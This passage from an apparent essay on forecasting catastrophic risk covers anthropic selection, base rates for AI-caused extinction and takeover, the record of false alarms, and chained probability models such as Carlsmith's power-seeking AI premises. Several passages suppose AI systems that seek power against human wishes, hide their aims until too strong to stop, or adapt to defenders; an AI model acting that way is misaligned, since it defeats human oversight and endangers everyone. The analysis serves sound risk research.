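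AI near misses are even harder to use. The incident databases include events that could plausibly have caused harm, but nobody knows what fraction of such events would lead to a major disaster, or whether the small failures of current systems have the same causes as the large failures people fear.

### What survival can show

No observer can find their own species' extinction in the record, however dangerous the past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call this effect the anthropic shadow. It can also hide lesser disasters, such as large asteroid impacts, if they would have prevented humans from evolving. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim's conclusion that such selection effects make it very uncertain how the history of natural pandemics relates to present risk.

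Researchers disagree about how much the anthropic shadow matters. Suppose there are 100 safe worlds, of which 90 survive to the present, and 100 dangerous worlds, of which ten survive. People in all the surviving worlds see a clean record. On the strongest version of the shadow argument, this record is no evidence about which kind of world they live in, because any observer in either kind would see the same thing. Critics reply that 90 of the 100 surviving worlds are safe, so a person in one of them should be 90% confident of living in a safe world. This is the answer that ordinary Bayesian updating gives. The two sides disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, or take it for granted and consider only what they observe.

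If survival counts as evidence, humanity's age puts a limit on natural extinction risk, as Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall argued in 2019. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction is 3/200,000, or one in 67,000, which is about 0.15% per century. This limit covers all natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural diseases and any that nobody has thought of.

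Other evidence supports the same conclusion and is less affected by the anthropic shadow. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk nearer to 0.01% per century, and the fossil record includes species that died out. Craters on the Moon also record impacts that did not threaten anyone on Earth.

The limit applies only to hazards that have been present at roughly the same level throughout those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years and general-purpose AI for four, so humanity's long survival is no evidence that either is safe. Natural disease only partly meets this condition, because air travel, crowded cities and factory farms may have made pandemics more dangerous than they were for most of human history, while medicine has made many diseases easier to survive.

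The limit that humanity's age places on the risk of natural extinction is still useful for ranking, because it shows how low an estimate for a new technology must be to fall below all natural hazards combined. Over the 75 years to 2100, the limit is 0.11%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project on AI, people who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Their figure also covers outcomes other than extinction, so the two are not strictly comparable, but even these sceptics' estimate was about as high as the limit for natural extinction.

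## Using earlier technologies and other precedents as a guide to AI

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on the risk from asteroids and natural disease, but it is no guide to a technology that is only a few years old. Some analysts therefore look for past events that resemble the arrival of very capable AI and could supply a base rate. Forecasters call this the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observe in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. In 2023, Freitas-Groff tried to find such a base rate for AI.

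### Six kinds of precedent

Freitas-Groff looked for precedents for "superhuman AGI", or artificial general intelligence that surpasses people. The study covers two outcomes: human extinction and takeover, which here means the share of humanity's resources that AI comes to control. The main figures are for the 50 years after such an AI arrives:

| Class of precedent | Extinction, range | Extinction, weighted mean | Takeover, weighted mean |
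|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0–67% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Threatening or major inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 14% |
| Product defects | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | – |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.5% | 0.07% | 31% |
| Known extinction threats | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% |

(For AI systems to date, the study prints a maximum of 0.1%, but that is its ten-year figure. Its yearly maximum comes to 0.5% over 50 years.)

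The species class gets the most weight. After humans spread around the world, about half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and the other seven have not caused any known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Averaged over 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. All three figures come from the same wave of extinctions, and the choice between them depends on whether AI would resemble humans in particular or clever animals in general.

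Those extinctions took thousands of years, so Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AI changes the world no faster than a new species does, which would make 50 years too short for any such extinctions. The other half goes to the assumption that AI does as much computation in 50 years as humans did in their whole history. Sudden change may also cause more extinctions, since humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia.

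Other human species might be a closer match than mammoths, as a reader suggested when the study appeared online. Freitas-Groff replied that of about 18 species in the human genus, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of *Homo sapiens*. That would be about 6%, but the evidence seemed too unclear to include.

The known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, give by far the lowest figures. Freitas-Groff suspects that these figures are too low for AI, since an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, while a system pursuing a goal might. The figures for AI systems to date come from curves fitted to a few dozen fatal incidents at most. Some curves give a yearly chance of zero for 8 billion deaths and one gives about one in 10,000, but none passed a statistical test of fit.

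The base rate for product defects depends heavily on which event is counted. Makers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, and regulators or companies withdraw 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. The chance of dying from recalled meat is about two in ten billion. It is hard to say which of these is the best comparison for a flaw in an AI system that kills everyone.

The study includes governments and corporations because they combine many minds and so might already count as superhuman. They control a large part of the world's wealth, but they consist of people, who often hand over resources willingly. Freitas-Groff derived no extinction figure from these cases.

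Together, the classes give a prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between one in 10,000 and one in six. The arithmetic mean is 4%, and the geometric mean, calculated using odds, is 0.03%. They differ because the largest figures dominate an arithmetic mean, while very small figures have much more influence on a geometric mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is 5%, but their geometric mean is about 0.1%.

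This technical choice is enough to change AI's rank. With 8 billion people and a period of 50 years, a 0.03% chance of extinction means 48,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of the current toll of war. A 4% chance means 6.4 million, close to the toll of tobacco. Both figures are also based on the assumption that superhuman AI arrives about now, and would be lower if they included the chance that it never arrives.

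The prior for takeover is much higher, at 5% to 60%, with a mean of about 16% to 26%, because history contains no human extinctions but many cases in which a new species, institution or invention transformed the world. Takeover in this sense does not require people to lose control, since they might still direct the AI systems that manage the resources. Freitas-Groff afterwards thought extinction less likely and AI more important than before, but still held personal estimates above all of these priors.

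### How the count of inventions sets the answer

People have invented many things that a reasonable observer might have expected to end humanity, and none has. If there have been k such inventions, the Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 0.5/(k + 1) that the next one causes extinction, but k is hard to determine.

Freitas-Groff counted past inventions in three ways. Grouping similar inventions gives nine categories and an estimate of 0.5/10, or 5%. Counting each invention separately gives 81 and an estimate of 0.5/82, or 0.6%. For the third count, Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies might plausibly threaten extinction and applied that share to the past, which gave about seven inventions and an estimate of 6.3%.

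The first two estimates describe the same history but differ eightfold because one is for a single invention and the other is for a category, which contains nine inventions on average. If the next nine inventions are as dangerous as the formula implies after 81 harmless ones, the chance that at least one of them causes extinction is 5.1%, almost exactly the estimate for a whole category. The choice between the estimates therefore depends on whether AI is one more invention, like a new type of bomb, or a new category, like explosives. With many companies releasing a stream of different models, AI looks more like a category, which favours the higher estimate.

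The grouping also determines how reassuring the record is. If each of the nine threatening categories had a 5% chance of causing extinction, there would be a 63% chance that none of them did, so the record would be unremarkable. If each of the 81 inventions had a 5% chance, there would be only a 1.6% chance that none did. But the 81 inventions are not independent trials, since several versions of the same weapon share most of their dangers. Some of the trials are also unfinished, because nuclear weapons could still cause a catastrophe.

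Freitas-Groff suggests treating the extinction estimates from this class as upper bounds, because the Jeffreys prior starts at 50% and leaves out everything else people know about how hard it would be to wipe out humanity. This is sensible for an invention with ordinary dangers, but it would be less safe for one that differs from all its predecessors.

### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom described that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black one so far, and it cannot put a ball back.

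Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons, which require materials that are very hard to produce. Nobody knew this before physicists worked out how fission behaves. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people bent on mass murder could then have destroyed many cities, and governments would have had little time to respond. In his view, humanity has avoided black balls mostly by luck, since it had no policy for recognising them.

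The formula treats past inventions as random draws from an urn of possible inventions. If people drew as many more threatening inventions as they have so far, the chance that at least one would cause extinction would be 29%, whether past inventions are counted as nine categories or 81 individual inventions. The figure is this high because of the prior the formula uses.

People choose what to work on and can develop defences first, so real inventions are not random draws from an urn. Later inventions may also be more powerful than earlier ones, which would make the early draws a poor sample of what remains. The urn analogy explains why a long run of survivable inventions is less reassuring than it seems, but it does not show that a black ball (a catastrophic invention) exists or that AI is one.

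### The record of warnings

Past warnings about technology are another kind of precedent. If most of them had proved unfounded, that would be some reason to discount warnings about AI. The largest review of supposed false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had cited as needless scares.

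A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the activity and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. Four of the 88 met both conditions:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
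| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a maize disease that American officials expected to ruin a second harvest.

The figure of 4 in 88 understates the share of warnings that were false. The claim that the vaccine causes autism was wrong, for example, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. Among only the real risks and the four false alarms, the false share is 4 in 32, or 13%. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, it would be 15 in 43, or 35%. If the 32 undecided cases were false too, it would be 63%. Some of those cases have probably come to look more like false alarms since 2013, as later research on mobile phones suggests.

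Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could classify non-existent risks as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that genuine false alarms are rare.

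The sample also consists only of warnings that somebody had already called false, so it leaves out the many that nobody disputes. The agency's first volume, published in 2001, had the opposite bias, since it covered only hazards such as asbestos, where warnings came long before effective action. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precautions and received no suitable ones. The two collections show that governments have often ignored good warnings and sometimes acted on bad ones, but they don't show how common each mistake is.

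An alarm can be reasonable even if it turns out to be false. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus that resembled the 1918 strain, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population, but no pandemic followed. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was appearing more often in vaccinated people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

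The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly 225 million dollars, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the United States 3.9 billion. In money alone, the programme would break even if it had a 6% chance of preventing losses on that scale, so officials could have been right to act even if a pandemic was very unlikely. They were slower to consider cheaper options, such as making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared.

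For AI, this record is mainly useful as a reason not to generalise too easily. Most of the 88 cases involved chemicals, medicines or food, and regulators could often study exposed people or laboratory animals. Warnings of human extinction are a different class, and none has come true so far. That may be very weak evidence because of the anthropic shadow, meaning that people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived.

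### Why an averted disaster looks like a false alarm

Warnings are hardest to score when people act on them. Suppose half of 100 warnings are about real dangers that would cause a disaster if ignored. If nobody acts, 50 disasters follow, and every warning not followed by a disaster was false. If people take precautions that prevent nine in ten disasters, only five follow, and 45 of the 95 warnings not followed by a disaster were about real dangers. The absence of a disaster then lowers the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 47%, so it is almost no evidence against the warning.

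To tell averted disasters from false alarms, we need evidence about the mechanism or about places that took no precautions. The ozone layer is the clearest case. Scientists had measured the damage and identified the chemistry behind it, and they could calculate what further CFC emissions would do. Some critics called the alarm a scare, but Hansen and Tickner class ozone depletion as a real risk.

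Experts still disagree about whether the repairs for the year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) were necessary. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and only minor faults occurred when the year changed. Sceptics point out that some countries that prepared much less also had little trouble. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from fixes that software suppliers had made elsewhere. Both sides may be partly right, since the repairs could have been necessary for banks and power companies but excessive for many other firms.

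Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is closer to a false alarm. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments, and at a meeting in Asilomar, California, the next year they agreed on safety rules. Further research convinced most of them that the common experiments were much safer than they had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules. The pause was short and the field flourished, so the mistake, if it was one, did little harm.

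Successful precautions can damage the reputation of the people who called for them. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer. American officials still allowed nitrites, which prevent botulism, but required bacon producers to use less and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about a year, these substances were undetectable in nearly all bacon. Two critics later called the episode one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". Hansen and Tickner think the risk was managed well.

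The same problem will affect warnings about AI. If companies add strong safeguards and no catastrophe follows, some people will credit the safeguards and others will say there was never any danger. The absence of a catastrophe could not settle the argument, but tests of what the systems would have done without the safeguards could help.

### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

All these comparisons assume that some precedent is similar enough to be worth counting. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no precedent is similar enough to extinction by AI. They accept that similarity is a matter of degree, because no event has a single correct reference class. Past cases predict a new one better when the processes behind them are more alike.

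Past experience is a very good guide to coin tosses. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data used, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder to predict. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, Tetlock suggested that forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of human extinction from AI is much harder to estimate than even these events. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and they see no information about either in animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents.

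They conclude that a government that restricts the release of AI models disadvantages people who could benefit from them, and owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a number without a sound basis does not provide that justification, even if the forecaster has been accurate on other questions. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they accept that past breakthroughs and disasters can offer qualitative insights.

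A related complaint is that opponents play "reference class tennis". One side brings up the mammoths, the other brings up failed prophecies of doom, and each rejects the other's comparison by saying that AI is different. The argument then returns to how AI works, the question that base rates were supposed to help with. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the view that AI is likely to kill everyone, calls the outside view a "conversation-halter" in one post. According to Freitas-Groff, much of the post objects to people who use a base rate to end a discussion. Because the outside view is supposed to work even when it feels wrong, they can dismiss any detailed argument against it.

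Freitas-Groff argues that an estimate should start from a base rate and then move up or down with arguments about the particular case. Some reference classes are also more plausible than others, and comparing them shows what someone must believe to reach a given estimate. In this study, the only class that gives an extinction probability well above 50% is the loss of megafauna to humans. Anyone who starts that high has to explain why AI would resemble humans and not the other great apes.

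Other defenders of forecasting add that nuclear escalation has no clear reference class either, yet governments have to judge how likely it is. People who call AI extinction a negligible risk are also estimating a probability, just less precisely. Putting numbers on their beliefs would reveal hidden disagreements and let them record how new evidence changes their minds.

The range from one in 10,000 to one in six is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since its ends differ by a factor of about 1,700, too wide for a government to use in deciding how much to spend. But their objection applies equally to low estimates, because a lack of good precedents is no reason to think that a risk is small. The exercise supports only the more modest claim that precedents alone do not justify confidence in either doom or safety. Even the bottom of the range depends on which classes a person accepts.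 Someone who trusted only the known extinction threats would start lower, at about one in 19,000.

### When a precedent transfers

Since the similarity of the underlying processes is what matters, a proposed precedent can be checked on four points. The harm should come about by the same mechanism and on the same scale. People should have the same chance to learn from failures. And the adversary should be the same, meaning that the hazard should be equally able, or unable, to work around defences. The answers below are rough judgements for one outcome, an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone:

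| Precedent | Same mechanism? | Same scale? | Same chance to learn? | Same adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car recalls | No | No | No | No |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | No | Partly | No | No |
| A very large asteroid | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Humans and large animals | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Similarity of mechanism is the easiest part of a comparison to overstate. Mammoths died from hunting and perhaps from changes to their habitat, neither of which is how people expect AI to kill. Freitas-Groff replies that both cases involve a newcomer that uses resources without regard for its neighbours. That description is fair, but it is broad enough to fit many newcomers that wiped out nothing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and yet never controlled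 the fate of mice. A stricter match is possible for asteroids, because the same physics governs small and large impacts, so astronomers can use thousands of small ones to estimate the frequency of large ones.

Scale matters because a defect can kill people who never used the product, not just its users. A high rate of car recalls is evidence that complex products often have flaws, and AI systems will presumably have them too. But the recall rate doesn't show how many of those flaws could be fatal to humanity.

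Researchers disagree most about whether AI will give people the chance to learn from failures. Car makers can study a crash and fix the same fault in other cars. CFCs did their damage slowly enough for governments to act after scientists had detected it. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, small failures will come first and engineers can correct them, so the record of ordinary technologies is a better guide. If a system could hide its aims until it was too strong to stop, people might get no useful warning, and that record would make AI look safer than it is.

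Asteroid figures are too low as a guide to AI because a capable AI system, or a criminal or enemy state using AI, might adapt to the plans of people defending against it, which an asteroid cannot do. Comparing AI to the humans who hunted mammoths can overstate the risk, because people design and test AI systems and can decide not to build them, while mammoths had no such control over humans.

A precedent that fails on one of these points may still be useful if we know which way it biases the estimate. When it fails on several and the biases run in different directions, as they do for the megafauna, the estimate needs a wider range. Some AI risks have much better precedents. Older telephone fraud is a good guide to scams with cloned voices, because the criminals, their methods and the typical losses are similar, and banks and police can learn from each case. Past epidemics and biological attacks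 do well on many of these points as precedents for a pathogen designed with AI, since the disease would still spread from person to person and the attacker would still be human. They are a poor guide to an AI system that acts against people on its own.

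## Modelling the steps to a catastrophe when no record applies

When no past case resembles a disaster closely enough, analysts can still break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each one separately. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment and use it for reactors, spacecraft and other systems that seldom fail. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates it with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, when a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a tank. Analysts could have taken rough probabilities for the fire and the crash from other aircraft.

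### Multiplying steps and adding paths

For a chain of steps A, B and C, the probability of the whole chain is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tyre bursts once in 1,000 flights, 10% of bursts puncture a fuel tank, 5% of punctures start a fire and half of those fires destroy the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft this way is then one in 400,000 per flight.

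Most disasters could happen in several ways, and a fault tree combines them. The analyst starts with the disaster and asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. Where several things must all go wrong, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them would be enough, the analyst can add the probabilities, which is roughly right if they are small.

Shared causes complicate the multiplication. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a one in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both, the risk of losing all cooling is 11 times as high. For systems like this, Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, which extend fault trees by recording how the state of one part changes the probabilities for the others. These networks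 require more skill and many more estimates than fault trees.

### From a crisis to nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, applied the method to nuclear war in 2008. A handout for his students, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, sets out the four steps:

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
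| The event leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

The product is 0.02% to 0.5% a year. The 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two steps, which have never happened.

For the third step, Hellman used the recollections of people involved in the 1962 crisis. President John F. Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was about 1%. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside, partly because Bundy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. The torpedoes are a good reason to go above 1%, but Kennedy did not know about them either, so they don't confirm his figure. Using Bundy's 1% would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002% a year.

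Hellman regards his result as a lower bound because it covers only crises over Cuba. He later replaced the first two steps with a count of one major crisis in 66 years. He considers a yearly risk of 10% too high, since the world has survived those years, and 0.1% too low, because at that rate the world could expect to get through most of 1,000 years, and about 15 such crises, without a nuclear war. He therefore settles on roughly 1%. The lower limit depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If Bundy's 1% were right, 15 crises would have only a 14% chance of leading to war, and a yearly risk below 0.1% would be quite possible.

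In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, those risks are about 1% and 17% a year. At 17% a year, the chance of four years without nuclear war is 48%, so its absence since 2022 is only weak evidence against the higher estimate.

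### Seven orders of magnitude from the same model

The dispute over laboratory escapes concerns experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, for example, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated the risk of such work in two steps. They put the chance that a worker becomes infected at 0.2% per laboratory-year, and the chance that the infection then spreads widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, they expected such a pandemic to kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier used the same data but estimated that his work would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years, so the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's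 range is 33 million times his estimate.

Fouchier (2015) gave much more credit to precautions in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, which describes staff who work in pairs when handling animals, use closed cabinets, wear masks and are vaccinated against the virus. Seven precautions that each cut the risk tenfold would together cut it by a factor of ten million, but only if they fail independently, and a badly run laboratory might neglect several at once.

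Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, applied the rule of three, by which a record without infections only puts an upper limit on the infection rate. They added that accidental infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in several other countries, and that most countries under-report such infections.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1%. This is far closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures than to Fouchier's. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* mentions 14 working on modified bird flu viruses in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's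 rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain for AI comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns AI systems that can make and carry out plans and that outperform people at important tasks. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

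| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This ends in the permanent disempowerment of almost everyone | 40% |
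| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes can double the result. Raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10%. Someone impressed by recent progress in AI might instead treat the first two as certain and leave the last four unchanged. This also gives 10%, even though their view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed.

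The reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed far more, with estimates from 0.00002% to over 77%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps helps to explain this range. If each of six figures is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. If someone is too optimistic by a factor of two at every step, the product is wrong by a factor of 64. Reviewers who are generally hopeful or generally worried about AI are likely to lean the same way at most steps.

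### Linked steps and missing paths

In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of one in 64. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to ignore the links between stages.

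Suppose half of all candidates like Trump are strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, and the other half are weak, with a 10% chance. A candidate of unknown strength has a 50% chance of surviving the first stage. Most candidates who survive it are strong, so the chance rises to 82% at the second stage and keeps rising after that. The chance of surviving all six stages is 27%, whereas multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%. Silver's method would have been sound if he had made each later figure conditional on success at the earlier stages. Estimates for AI need the same conditioning, because a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where people are bad at controlling them.

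Adding steps can also lower an estimate for no good reason, since people hesitate to call anything 99% likely. Six steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%. If an analyst splits each step in two and assigns 80% to each of the twelve, the result falls to 7%.

An estimate may also be too low because it leaves out some paths to catastrophe. Hellman's chain leaves out crises over Taiwan, for example, and Carlsmith's leaves out people who use AI as a weapon. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also restrict their model to AI takeover and acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would raise the total risk.

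### Scenario writers and insurers

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to look for missing paths. One group writes detailed stories of disasters that have not happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often each would occur and how much it would cost. The method is based on an American government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues imagine a terrorist who uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

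The loss model assumes that each kind of disaster occurs at random, with an average yearly rate λ and an average loss ξ, so its expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An imagined attack that would happen once in 200 years and cost 40 billion dollars adds 200 million dollars a year to the total. The total covers past and imagined events. It omits events that nobody has thought of, but each round of stories should leave fewer of them.

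Keeping the two groups separate guards against the common bias of judging a vivid story more likely than it is. The underwriters can read a frightening scenario and still give it a rate close to zero. However, they have no actual losses to check their figures against. Carpenter and colleagues also concede that real disasters may come in clusters, which their model ignores, and that a hostile AI system might choose attacks that people had failed to imagine. They give no probability for an AI catastrophe. Their approach suits a subway attack better than extinction, because insurers can't put a price on extinction.

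Wisakanto and colleagues stay closer to engineering practice in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). In their method, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, trace how each could lead to harm in the wider world, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. This makes the search for paths more systematic, but the likelihoods still come largely from judgement.

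### When the argument itself is wrong

As with the tiny estimates of extinction from nuclear war, the chance of a mistake can far outweigh the calculated risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about its probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid but has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Multiplying these two chances gives a risk of one in a million from a wrong argument. The case where the argument is right adds about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

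A smaller calculated risk would hardly change this total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 in connection with particle physics experiments. Even with a calculated risk that small, the total would still be one in a million under the same assumptions about error.

The chance that an argument is wrong is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can be wrong in its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million tons' worth because their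 model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

A safety study for an American particle collider had a different flaw. It put the chance of destroying the Earth below one in 500 million a year, partly because the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would have been alive to observe any other outcome. They allowed for this and calculated a limit of less than one in a trillion, so the danger was no greater than the study had claimed.

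The best protection against a flawed argument is a second argument that doesn't depend on it. Physicists had three reasons to think that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped natural ones without being harmed. And if such black holes could quickly consume the Earth, natural ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

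For AI, the formula changes the estimate less and can raise or lower it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Carlsmith's original 5% rests on a bad argument. If the true risk in that case is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 4.2%, and if it is 30%, the estimate rises to 10%. The correction in these examples is at most twofold, compared with a thousandfold for the report. People who put the chance of AI causing extinction at one in a billion have much more reason to worry about errors in their argument than people who put it at 5%.

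### How earlier estimates turned out

Nuclear reactors provide one of the few long tests of the method. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published the first full risk assessment of American nuclear power stations, which estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reactors around the world have since run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so by that estimate about one core should have melted. Three major accidents have happened, at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, when three of the plant's reactors melted down.

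If one accident was expected, three or more would still happen about 8% of the time, so the record counts against the estimate but does not refute it. The comparison is also rather unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one partial meltdown in about 4,500 reactor-years, which had a 20% chance of happening if the estimate was right. Fukushima showed the weakness of assuming that safety systems fail independently, because the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once.

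The fault trees were more useful than the headline number. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. In 1978, the year before the accident, a review panel concluded that the method was valuable but that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

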